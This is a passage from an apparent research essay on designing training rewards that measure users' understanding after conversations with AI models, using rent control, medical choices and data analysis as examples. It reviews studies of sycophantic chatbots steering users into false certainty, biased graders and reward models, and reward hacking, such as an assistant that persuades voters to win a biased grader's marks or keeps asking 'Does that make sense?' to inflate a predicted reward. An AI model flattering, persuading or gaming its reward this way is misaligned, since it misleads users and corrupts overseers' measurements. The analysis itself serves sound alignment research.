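A comparison group that answers both times without talking to the assistant would remove much of this distortion. But detecting a difference of 0.1 in M would take about 1,000 voters per group, according to the formula used earlier for hindsight ratings, assuming that starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points and that changes scatter around the line by 20. A developer could therefore calculate M for an assistant but not for a single conversation.

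The closest human data come from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, which had such a comparison group. Before each of ten tasks, 1,500 participants said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an AI that offered 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet among participants who talked to the AI, those with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than their counterparts who didn't. A more sycophantic version weakened this convergence but didn't make people diverge. The researchers measured choices, not beliefs, but the result corresponds to a negative slope. Of 249 experts they surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. A developer would have to measure whether flattering conversation hardens users' views rather than assume that it does.

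### Why honest evidence can have a predictable effect

The property means only that voters can't predict the direction of their own change, and an assistant that knows more than they do often can. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) proved in *Information Validates the Prior* that, under fairly general conditions, two people who start with different beliefs each expect new evidence to bring the other closer to their own view.

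Suppose a voter thinks there is a 30% chance that the cap will reduce supply, and the assistant puts the chance at 80%. They agree that a certain kind of study is right 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, a study that finds a reduction would raise the voter's belief to 63%, and one that finds no reduction would lower it to 10%.

| | Chance that the study finds a reduction | Voter's expected later belief |
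|---|---|---|
| As the voter sees it | 38% | 30% |
| As the assistant sees it | 68% | 46% |

The voter expects no change on average, while the assistant expects a rise of 16 points. They differ because they disagree about what the study will probably find, and neither is making a mistake. In the experiments in *How We Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2025), people also expected evidence to move others towards their own view, though they expected little more movement from accurate sources than from poor ones.

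If the assistant has already read the study, it can predict the voter's response even better. Penalizing it for any change in belief it could foresee would discourage it from telling voters what it knows. A fairer test would use only the voter's own starting belief, as M does, and would cover many questions. Each of He and colleagues' slopes draws on more than 100 questions, some of which turn out one way and some the other. All the voters in the rent-control example face the same question, and if the cap would reduce supply, good evidence should tend to raise everyone's estimate. That can produce a strongly negative M, like the −0.5 in the table, even when the advice is sound, so for a single question only a positive M would suggest a problem.

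Even a positive M doesn't prove poor reasoning. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that people can rationally expect their own views to harden when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning it isn't obvious how to respond to it. Evidence on contested questions is often ambiguous in this way.

### Separating evidence from deference

Another approach scores the size of each change, and so works for individuals. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, ask a model how likely a claim is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the belief the model should hold after seeing the evidence:

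p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the starting belief, and t and f are the probabilities of the evidence if the claim is true or false. The reference comes entirely from the model's own answers. For a voter with a starting belief of 40%, who thinks a study's finding would be 60% likely if the cap reduces supply and 30% likely if it doesn't, the result is 57%. If the voter leaves the conversation at 85%, something other than the study has moved them, perhaps the assistant's confidence. But an assistant could hide this by also persuading the voter that the finding was stronger evidence than it is.

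Atwell and colleagues used the method to test models for sycophancy on moral judgements and other uncertain questions. A model that shifts when a user states an opinion may just be treating the opinion as evidence, so they compared the shift with the one that followed the same opinion from a named third party. The extra shift for the user was equivalent to a move from 50% to 52% for GPT-4o mini, and from 50% to 76% for a small Llama model.

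They then trained the Llama model to give answers closer to those implied by Bayes' rule. One version shifted far less for users, from 50% to 53%, but it also deferred to third parties, which the original hardly did. Its total shift when a user stated an opinion fell by only a third. A developer who measured only the difference between users and third parties would overestimate the improvement.

### Consistent beliefs that are false

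A voter can respond to evidence as Bayes' rule requires and still end up badly misinformed if someone else chooses the evidence. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with perfectly rational users who start out 50% confident in a claim. In each of 100 rounds, the user voices an opinion and the chatbot picks one of two facts to mention. A sycophantic chatbot picks the fact that best supports the user's opinion, or makes something up.

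When every reply was sycophantic, half the users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Limiting the chatbot to true facts made this rarer, but it still happened more often than with an impartial chatbot, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) similarly concludes, from a mathematical argument, that examples chosen to fit a user's hypothesis make the user more confident but no better informed.

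The unwarned users' only mistake is to think that the chatbot picks its facts at random. *Tests of Bayesian Rationality* (Molavi, 2021) shows that when people are wrong about how their evidence comes about, almost any pattern of change in their beliefs is compatible with Bayes' rule, including one in which everybody's belief rises every time. A martingale test is therefore valid only if people are right about how their evidence comes about. A failed test might mean that voters reasoned badly, or that they reasoned well but misjudged how the assistant selects what it tells them. A developer would want to know about either problem, but the two have different remedies.

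A before-and-after test could also miss the harm entirely. With a fully sycophantic chatbot, half of Chandra and colleagues' users end up sure of the truth and half sure of the falsehood, so the average belief stays at 50%. M can't be calculated either, because all the users started with the same belief. Measuring beliefs again partway through would help, since users who lean one way by then will tend to move further in that direction. Repeated measurements also allow the test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, which compares how much a person's beliefs move with how much more certain the person becomes. A voter whose belief swings repeatedly between 30% and 70% but who ends up no more certain would fail this test.

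Voters who pass all these tests have consistent beliefs and changed them by about as much as they should have, given how they interpreted the evidence. They may still be wrong about the cap. They may also be unable to say how it would affect landlords, because the tests use only the probabilities they report and don't require explanations.

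## How the assistant's own views can become the standard of correctness

Tests of how beliefs change can work without a reference answer, but a developer who wants to judge voters' reasons needs a standard to compare them with. When there is no answer key, a language model will often supply that standard. If that model favours one side of a contested question, agreeing with it starts to count as understanding. The evidence for this risk comes mostly from measurements of models and graders, including some reward models built for training. None of the studies below trained an assistant on its users' understanding of a contested question.

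### Where an opinion can enter

A developer might use a language model at six points in computing the reward:

| What the model does | How its opinion could affect scores on rent control |
|---|---|
| Chooses the questions | Most of them concern the supply of flats, few concern evictions |
| Writes the model answer | It treats lost flats as the main effect and tenants' security as a minor one |
| Grades explanations | It gives higher marks to conclusions it would reach itself |
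| Plays the user | The simulated voter fills gaps in arguments it already accepts |
| Simulates outcomes | Supply falls in every simulated city |
| Defines an informed voter | Anyone who still supports the cap counts as uninformed |

Bias in the choice of questions is hard to spot because each question can be fair. A ten-question test might have seven questions about supply and three about tenants who have to move, all with documented answers. A voter who knows everything about supply and nothing about tenants scores 7, and a voter with the opposite knowledge scores 3. An assistant with limited time will therefore teach supply first.

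A model answer can add a verdict to the facts. If it includes the claim that rent caps help current tenants but harm renters on balance, a grader who follows it will deduct marks from a voter who weighs the two effects differently, even though how to weigh them is the contested part of the question.

The model has the most power when it defines an informed voter. Nobody can supply the full information that "correct voting" requires, so a developer might ask a model to predict how informed voters would choose. If it predicts that they would reject the cap, the assistant can raise its score only by changing supporters' minds. This would count as learning, much as an adviser can score well on concordance by shifting a patient's goals.

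### How a biased grader rewards persuasion

Suppose a model grades voters' explanations out of 10. Its instructions say to judge the reasoning and ignore the conclusion, but it leans against rent control. A fair grader would give every sound explanation 7 and every thin one 4. This one gives:

| Explanation | Concludes against the cap | Concludes for the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 8 | 6 |
| Thin | 5 | 3 |

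Two hypothetical assistants each talk to 100 voters who start out evenly divided on the cap. One explains both sides. The other argues against the cap, winning over many voters but leaving fewer able to explain the issue than the first does. Within each group, supporters and opponents are equally likely to give a sound explanation.

| | Explains | Persuades |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who give a sound explanation | 80 | 60 |
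| Voters who end up against the cap | 50 | 90 |
| Average mark from a fair grader | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Average mark from the biased grader | 6.4 | 6.6 |

The biased grader gives a higher score to the assistant that taught fewer people. A sound explanation earns 3 marks more than a thin one, and a conclusion against the cap earns 2 marks more than one in favour, so persuading three voters to oppose the cap earns as many marks as teaching two.

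This can happen even if the assistant has no opinion of its own, because training strengthens whatever raises the score, such as leaving out the best argument for the cap or ending on the supply problem. A smaller lean would have less effect at first. But once all the assistant's replies teach about equally well, their scores will differ mainly because voters reach different conclusions, and training will favor the replies that lead voters to the higher-scoring ones.

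### The priorities behind medical advice

Models favour particular answers to questions of value. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) put 50 clinical dilemmas to 12 models and 25 American physicians. Each dilemma offered two medically reasonable options that served different values. One was whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily, which would protect the patient but override their wishes.

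The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. Each model answered every case ten times, and the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of cases. Models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians.

The researchers used logistic regression, as the arthritis study did for patients' goals, to estimate how much four values influenced the choices: autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoiding harm, and justice. They converted the resulting weights to shares of 100% to get a profile of priorities. Autonomy's share was 43.7% for the physicians as a group, but between 6.1% and 12.8% for four models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. The other eight models fell within the range of individual physicians.

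The exact shares are uncertain. When other physicians relabelled which values each option served, the top priority changed for half the models, but the ranking of models by how far they were from the physicians stayed mostly the same.

The models' written answers typically discussed values on both sides before recommending one option, so they gave little sign of these priorities. A grader that checks only whether a reply mentions both sides would pass a model that reaches the same verdict every time. Individual physicians can be just as opinionated, but a patient can ask another physician. A reward based on one model applies the same priorities to every training conversation.

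*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether four models changed their advice when patients stated preferences, such as putting quality of life ahead of living longer. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 to 5. The average change ranged from about half a point for Gemini 3 Pro to about one point for DeepSeek-R1, or 0.13 to 0.27 of the largest possible change. The paper also calls this 3% to 7% of the possible shift, which doesn't match its own figures. Yet the models acknowledged the patient's values every time. Telling GPT-5.2 to list those values first didn't make its advice more responsive.

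The experiment used only two cases and had no standard for how much the advice ought to change. A patient with chest discomfort, for example, may need the same tests whatever they prefer. The models' default recommendations are more relevant to grading. With no preferences stated, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. A developer who used one model's recommendation as the reference would be deciding how aggressively to treat patients by choosing that model.

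### Political positions and their effect on readers

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models questions from a large survey of American voters. They use "ideology" to mean a stable pattern in a model's answers and make no claim about its beliefs. All the models they placed on the voters' scale fell on the Democratic side, and removing the instruction to answer as a voter made little difference.

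Within these overall positions, views differ widely by topic. Mistral Large, for example, gave liberal answers on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. A developer therefore can't infer which way a grader leans on rent control from its general political score.

Much of the leftward lean seems to come from the developers' own training. In three model families, the version trained to follow instructions was 1.0 to 3.4 points further left than the version before that training, on a scale where strong Democrats and strong Republicans are about seven points apart.

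Aldahoul and colleagues also tested whether such positions influence people. In their experiment, 1,523 Americans considered proposals on guns, immigration, policing and taxes, most of them after a three-minute conversation with a model. The researchers picked models whose survey answers leaned one way on the topic, then told some to argue for a side and others only to stay on topic. The models told to argue shifted people's positions by 10.6 percentage points more than those told only to stay on topic, which had no detectable effect.

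This is reassuring about short, ordinary conversations. But training an assistant with a reward that gives a higher score to one conclusion could have the same effect as the instruction in the experiment.

An assistant may also side with whoever it is answering. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, found that Reddit comments probably written with AI help tended to echo the post they replied to, whether it was liberal or conservative. A grader that did the same with voters' explanations would not consistently favor one side, but it would still grade them on agreement instead of reasoning.

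### What graders and reward models prefer

Reward models matter most here because their scores go directly into training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten of them, all built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

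Reward models built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, while those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement. One developer had trained a pair of these models on the same human preferences, and the top answer was "Love" for the Gemma version and "Freedom" for the Llama version. The difference also persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models. Single words are very different from explanations of housing policy, but a developer evidently can't assume that human ratings alone determine what a reward model favours.

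*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models' scores for survey answers with the opinions of 60 groups of Americans. The models' scores largely favored the same groups' opinions, and most closely matched those of Southerners with less formal education. Prompting the models to take another group's perspective didn't remove the bias. Aldahoul and colleagues found a different pattern in chat models, so testing an assistant for bias can't replace testing the reward model that grades it.

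Choosing graders from across the political range may not produce a neutral midpoint either. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had three models from across that range score a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced text. On a scale where positive numbers mean left, the average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5. All three models gave the balanced text similar scores, so averaging them didn't produce a zero. The text itself may have leaned slightly left, but there is no neutral instrument to check it with.

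Graders may also favour their own writing. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models check replies against lists of yes-or-no requirements. They measured

self-preference = share of its own failures a grader passes / share of unrelated models' failures it passes

On a measure of self-preference, a fair grader scores 1, and a model that favors its own answers scores higher. GPT-5 scored 20 on programming problems where tests could establish the truth, although 97% of its verdicts were right. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with requirements written by people, self-preference shifted some models' total scores by up to 10 points. The bias affected requirements about communication more than those about accuracy. However, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.71 on HealthBench, meaning that it graded itself more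 harshly than it graded others.

When users explain back what they learned, the grader reads their words instead of the assistant's, but users often repeat what an assistant told them. If the same model teaches and grades, it could score a copied sentence higher than a sentence the user worked out alone, though none of these studies tested this.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that much apparent self-preference arises because models grade badly on questions they can't answer themselves. The researchers replaced a grader's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and the grader often preferred that one too. On average, this effect explained 89.6% of the self-preference measured in four earlier experimental designs. Once the researchers accounted for it, about half of the individual results were no longer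 statistically significant.

On contested questions, a grader has no correct answer to check against, so other features of an explanation may sway it. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two models marked essays down for informal or non-native phrasing. A voter who gives sound reasons in such phrasing could lose marks too.

### Grading reasons and sharing out the work

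The simplest remedy is to ask the grader whether an explanation has specific features, such as naming a mechanism, and never whether it is good overall. *JudgeProfile* (2026) gives this some support. When two judge models disagreed about which of two replies was better, they still agreed on 85.9% of judgements about the replies' individual features, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two answers about home workouts while largely agreeing on what each answer was like.

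In the rent-control example, a grader that counted mechanisms, conditions and opposing reasons would be less able to favour a conclusion. But it would also give full marks to a tidy argument built on a false premise, and its opinion could still influence which reasons it judged relevant.

A tenants' association and a landlords' association could each write half the test questions and reject any that assume a disputed point. That would replace the seven-to-three split with an even one. But people still looking for a flat belong to neither association, and each side could veto the questions it finds most awkward. Developers also couldn't organise this for every topic that users raise, only for a few important ones.

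Supporters and opponents could also grade the explanations, as opponents do in the ideological Turing test. Their biases cancel out only if they are equally strong. If opponents give their own side 3 extra marks and supporters give theirs 1, the average still favours the opponents' side by 1 mark. Human graders are too slow for most training, and if models played these roles, the grades would again depend on a model's idea of what each side thinks.

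Averaging also hides disagreement, because an explanation that gets 9 from one side and 3 from the other has the same average as one that gets 6 from both. Reporting both scores would show the difference, and such differences are likely to be common. Aldahoul and colleagues had three judge models classify replies to real political questions as liberal, conservative or neutral, and the judges' agreement was only 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

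Training needs a single number, however. A developer could use the lower of the two marks, here 3 and 6. This would reward explanations that both sides accept, but it would also give each side a veto and may teach the assistant to be bland. Leaving out conversations on which the graders disagree would avoid the veto but discard the most contested material.

Using another developer's model as the grader removes direct self-preference. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of bias about international conflicts, used a Claude model to grade only models from other companies. When a Chinese model, GLM-4.7, graded the same answers, the model ranking and main conclusions held. Hiding the countries' names also changed the scores very little.

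But a new grader may interpret the instructions differently. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared three possible graders and found that Cohere's model applied the rule about refusals backwards. The same check found almost no self-preference in Gemini, so changing graders can introduce a larger error than it removes. Models from different companies also share errors. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a panel of five models reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

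### Swapping the conclusion

A mirrored test changes which side a text takes, keeps everything else as similar as possible, and checks whether the treatment changes. To test a grader, a developer could take explanations that set out both sides of rent control and add a final sentence that opposes the cap in one copy and supports it in the other. Then

lean = average of (mark for the copy against − mark for the copy in favour)

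The biased grader in the example has a lean of 2 marks. A smaller lean takes more pairs to detect. If the differences between copies have a standard deviation of 2 marks, detecting a lean of 0.2 marks requires about 785 pairs. The developer would also have to repeat the test during training, because the assistant changes what users write.

The test needs explanations that fit either verdict. Most don't, because a good reason to support the cap makes no sense as a reason to oppose it. Asking a model what it thinks of rent control is easier but may mislead. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models were more persuasive when they argued for positions they already favoured, yet a judge model rated their arguments for the opposite positions as clearer and better supported.

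Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a mirrored test of assistants' replies. It contains 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as essays for and against a party's health policy. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether both requests in a pair got equally helpful and detailed answers:

| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
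| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic wrote the test and graded it with its own model, although two competitors scored slightly higher. Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs they both graded, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models are more consistent than people, but the models may also share blind spots.

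Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes where the two graders differed. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply said only that the issue was complex, or in which one side's case was noticeably stronger. Claude gave such pairs failing grades. The score therefore depends partly on how a grader interprets "even-handed".

The test also measures what the assistant writes rather than what anyone learns from it, so a model that writes two equally slick pieces of propaganda would pass.

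### When balance misleads

The main objection to all these remedies is that neutrality can become false balance. If the evidence clearly favours one side, equal treatment misinforms people, and a grader that gives both conclusions the same mark may reward a mistake. A gap between the two copies in a mirrored test can be justified if one contains a false claim that the other doesn't.

The best reply is to grade an explanation in parts. Factual claims keep a reference, and value judgements don't. For a voter who supports the cap, this might look as follows:

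| What the voter writes | Reference | What earns marks |
|---|---|---|
| "New buildings are exempt" | The text of the proposal | Being right |
| "Some owners sold up after another city's cap" | A study of that city | Reporting the finding and its limits |
| "That won't happen here" | None yet | Giving reasons and saying what would change the forecast |
| "Keeping people in their homes matters most" | None | Knowing what the other side values |

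A voter who gets the exemption wrong loses marks whichever side they are on, and their final verdict doesn't affect the marks. Separating facts from verdicts in this way can also help check the assistant's own replies. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses judge models to flag four faults separately: ignoring trade-offs, loaded framing, omitting one side's facts or arguments, and moral judgements that go beyond the evidence. An assistant that plainly states an unwelcome finding shouldn't trigger any of these flags, but one that adds what voters ought to do about it should trigger the last.

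The division is harder to apply to a claim such as "rent control reduces the supply of flats". Someone who considers this settled would deduct marks from voters who doubt it, while someone who considers it open would let the assistant skip much of the research. Narrower claims help, because people who disagree about rent control in general can often agree on what one study found after a city introduced a particular cap. But a developer still has to decide how many such studies are enough to settle a general claim.

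### Who decides what is settled

At present, developers make that decision for their own models. Anthropic asks Claude to be factually accurate, to represent several perspectives "where there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus", and to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognize. These rules don't include a way to establish whether a consensus exists. *Claude's constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it wants from the model, has final authority over the company's other guidance.

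Anthropic also trains on some of these aims, using reinforcement learning to reward replies that fit chosen character traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Training for this trait rewards how replies come across, not what users understand. It could also conflict with accuracy, because stating a well-established fact may look partisan when one party disputes it.

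OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* discusses the Spec's section "Assume an objective point of view". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, summarizes a version in which this is a user-level rule, as is presenting perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. OpenAI says users and developers can override most of the Spec's guidelines. Anthropic likewise lets businesses that build on its models configure them to reflect the businesses' own values, within its usage policy. A landlords' association could therefore offer tenants an assistant that argues against rent control, whatever the default is.

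Companies also set these defaults under political pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicized its even-handedness work while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". A month earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), OpenAI had said that GPT-5 showed less political bias than its previous models in OpenAI's own tests. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed way to define or measure political bias.

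Letting outside experts decide which claims are settled would reduce developers' influence, but economists and tenants' lawyers would probably disagree about rent control, and someone would have to choose the experts. A developer could at least publish the claims its grader treats as settled, with a source for each, so that people on either side could challenge them one by one.

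## Putting the signals together for advice, research help and contested topics

Once a developer lists the claims that count as settled, a grader can check them against their sources, but the rest of the reward has to come from what users can do. No single signal covers a whole question, so the developer needs several. Researchers have tested most of the parts below as measurements and a few as training rewards. The combinations are proposals, and nobody has trained an assistant on any of them.

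### A reward for each case

| | Patient choosing a knee treatment | Researcher reviewing studies | Voter weighing rent control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Three factual questions, one new situation ("six weeks of physiotherapy haven't helped"), and the choice itself | Find the unsupported claims in a draft summary, and say what would change the conclusion | Say what a revised proposal changes, and give reasons on both sides |
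| Timing | Goals beforehand, questions after two days, choice after six weeks | Same day, with the assistant switched off | One week later |
| Reference | Hospital leaflet and the patient's earlier goals | The studies themselves | Text of the proposal, named studies, and reasons both sides accept as relevant; none for the verdict |
| Grader | Program for the facts, language model for the new situation, clinicians' table matching goals to treatments | Language model, with a person checking a sample | Language model with a checklist, after a mirrored test for bias |
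| Score | 0.4 × facts + 0.3 × new situation + 0.3 × fit with goals | 0.5 × understanding + 0.5 × validity of the finished work | 0.5 × revised proposal + 0.5 × reasons on the weaker side |
| Likeliest gaming | Pushing undecided patients into a choice | Simplifying the analysis until it is easy to explain | Giving voters reasons to recite |

The weights are invented, and small choices about scoring can matter as much as they do. Suppose a patient answers two of the three factual questions correctly and handles the new situation well, for a score of 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.3 = 0.57. If undecided patients get nothing for the last part, the assistant gains by pushing them to choose, as with the combined score for arthritis. The developer could instead drop that part for undecided patients and rescale the rest, which gives 0.57 / 0.7 = 0.81. A patient who chooses gets 0.87 if the treatment fits and 0.57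 if it doesn't, so pushing raises the expected score only if the assistant has better than an 81% chance of picking the treatment that fits.

The draft in the researcher's probe should contain planted errors of varying difficulty, because an error that everyone misses gives every assistant the same score. In one test of this kind, described below, 70% of people noticed that an analysis had wrongly left out everyone who didn't use a certain tool, but nobody noticed that the text misdescribed near-zero correlations.

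### When understanding costs finished work

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use an AI agent for data analysis. Their October study gave each person 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave. The data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute measure of leaving. Without guidance, the agent built this measure from the same columns it then used to predict it, so its accuracy of about 90% was meaningless.

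The researchers scored the work for completeness (whether it contained the required parts) and validity (whether it avoided mistakes such as the circular prediction). From recordings, they also judged what each session had mainly achieved:

| Session ended in | Sessions | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human understanding | 7 | 23% | 62% |
| Task completion | 12 | 74% | 52% |

The remaining participant declined to build anything. Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone five questions, such as what the model predicted and from which data, and marked each answer yes, partial or no. Dividing people by these marks gives a similar result. Those who understood more had completed 30% of the work on average, compared with 76% for the others. Their work was somewhat more valid, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Two designers handed in complete work and scored zero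 for understanding. A data scientist who answered every question had completed an eighth of the task.

Everyone had the same agent, so these differences come from how people used it and what they already knew. Five of the seven people in the understanding group were experts. The time limit also sharpened the conflict, since the company had given job applicants several days for the same task. Ma and colleagues present the findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test. The findings don't establish that an assistant trained to teach would cut output by two thirds.

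These sessions suggest how a developer would be trading completeness and validity against understanding. With equal weights on all three, the seven sessions would outscore the twelve only if their average understanding was more than 41 points higher. With all the weight on understanding, an assistant could do best by leaving most of the work undone. The researcher's reward above includes validity rather than completeness because agents already produce work that looks complete. That reward would have to count missing work as invalid, or an assistant could avoid mistakes by producing nothing.

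### Adding scores or setting a gate

A weighted sum lets a high score on one part make up for a low score on another. That is reasonable for most parts but dangerous for facts, because users can learn a false account very well. A gate gives no credit for understanding unless the reply passes its factual checks. With F for the share of checked claims that are right and U for the user's understanding score, the two versions are

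weighted sum = 0.5 × F + 0.5 × U

gated reward = 0.5 × F + 0.5 × U × pass

where pass is 1 if every checked claim is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose three replies explain the same set of studies to the researcher. The first is clear, the second is vivid but misreports two results out of ten, and the third is accurate but dense:

| Reply | F | U | Weighted sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
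| Clear | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Vivid, with two errors | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Dense | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The weighted sum ranks the vivid reply first. Raising the weight on facts above 0.6 would put the clear reply ahead, but at 0.7 its lead over the dense reply shrinks from 0.15 to 0.09, which weakens the assistant's incentive to explain things well. The gate penalizes the errors without reducing the reward for clarity.

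Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar tradeoff when they trained models on weighted lists of criteria for medical and scientific answers. Even when a strong model graded the answers during training, judge models that used the lists preferred the trained model, while judges that rated overall quality preferred the untrained one. Training had made the answers more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise. This supports protecting factual accuracy from being traded for other qualities, but the researchers didn't test a gate, and the study involved no users.

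A strict gate also magnifies the checker's mistakes. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, a reply with ten true claims has only a 60% chance of passing (0.95¹⁰), while one with three has an 86% chance, so the assistant would learn to make fewer claims. A developer could send failed claims to a second checker, or fail a reply only for errors that would affect the user's decision. The probe should also cover facts that a cautious assistant might leave out.

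### Testing a few conversations and predicting the rest

Since few users will sit a test, a developer could probe a small share of conversations and train a reward model to estimate the result for the others:

1. Choose one conversation in twenty at random, after it has ended.
2. Probe the user and grade the response.
3. Train a model to predict that grade from the conversation alone.
4. Use its predictions as the reward for the other nineteen.
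5. Test new users as the assistant changes, and retrain the predictor on their results.

Nobody has done this with users' understanding. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, did it with expert judgements of short stories and research plans, using a stronger language model as the expert. A reward model that learned from the expert's full written assessments, and got new ones during training, achieved all the improvement of direct expert grading with a third to a tenth as many assessments. With as few as a twentieth as many, it achieved about 80% of the improvement for stories. Even the versions that used the fewest assessments began with about 3,000, so testing users in a small share of conversations may mean testing thousands of people.

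A reward model that learned only from the expert's numerical scores did much worse. Within 200 training steps of each update, the score the reward model predicted for the assistant was rising while the expert's score fell. A developer should therefore record what users misunderstood as well as their marks.

The predictor will learn from anything that accompanies understanding, even if it doesn't cause understanding. Suppose a fifth of users write "that makes sense", and they average 0.7 on the probe while everyone else averages 0.5, for an overall average of 0.54. If the assistant learns to ask "Does that make sense?" until every user says yes, the predicted average rises to 0.7 while the actual average stays at 0.54.

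Real predictors, such as the thinking aloud that Li and colleagues measured, have the same weakness. Their Othello data also show a worse problem, which is that people who often asked for the solution tended to do better while the assistant was available (a correlation of +0.375) but worse once it was gone. A predictor trained on success during the conversation would favour asking for the solution, even though that goes with poorer performance later.

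Ye and Benton found that there was sometimes no real improvement even when predicted and expert scores were positively correlated, and that the correlation weakened during training. Measuring the reward perfectly wouldn't remove the problem entirely. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows in a small simulation that a trait that accompanies good answers becomes more common, even when the reward doesn't depend on it.

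Recommendation systems already use predictions of delayed results. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system that adds predicted long-term rewards to predicted immediate engagement, with weights chosen to improve retention without reducing engagement. However, a company has to ask users whether they understood, whereas it can record their return visits automatically.

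### How many people and how much money

By the formula used earlier for hindsight ratings, detecting a difference of 0.05 between two assistants when individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 takes

n = 7.85 × (0.25² + 0.25²) / 0.05² ≈ 392 users per group

for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level. A difference of 0.1 would take only about 98 per group, and a difference of 0.02 about 2,450. Adjusting for a test taken beforehand can reduce these numbers. If the earlier scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the later ones, 392 falls to about 250.

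If the conversation and probe take 20 minutes, paying two groups of 392 people costs about $3,900 at the $15 an hour that Li and colleagues offered, or $13,000 at the $50 an hour that Ma and colleagues paid professionals. That is affordable for an occasional comparison but not for every training step. Researchers would also have to recruit more than 784 people to end up with two full groups. Only 165 of the 270 people recruited for Li and colleagues' first experiment completed it, partly because the researchers screened out skilled players.

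Delay is harder to overcome, because by the time patients report their choices after six weeks, the developer may have replaced the assistant several times. Early questions could supply the training reward, and later ones could show whether the early scores predict anything that matters. If patients who do well after two days choose no better after six weeks than those who do poorly, the developer should change the early questions.

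### The main rival: expert rubrics

Expert rubrics avoid most of this expense because they score the reply. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and financial professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria for judging the answers. Each task has 10 to 30 criteria with weights from −10 to 10, so a reply can lose points for harmful or irrelevant content. A second group of experts reviewed the rubrics and agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

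A language model can then apply the rubric to any number of replies within seconds. GPT-4.1's verdicts agreed with experts' about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.61 versus 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Developers have also trained models on rubrics many times.

But a good reply can leave the user no better off. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Doctors had written the answer key. Some participants used one of three language models, while others used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

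| Who answered | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Models at some point while talking to users | 66–73% |
| People after talking to a model | Under 34.5% |

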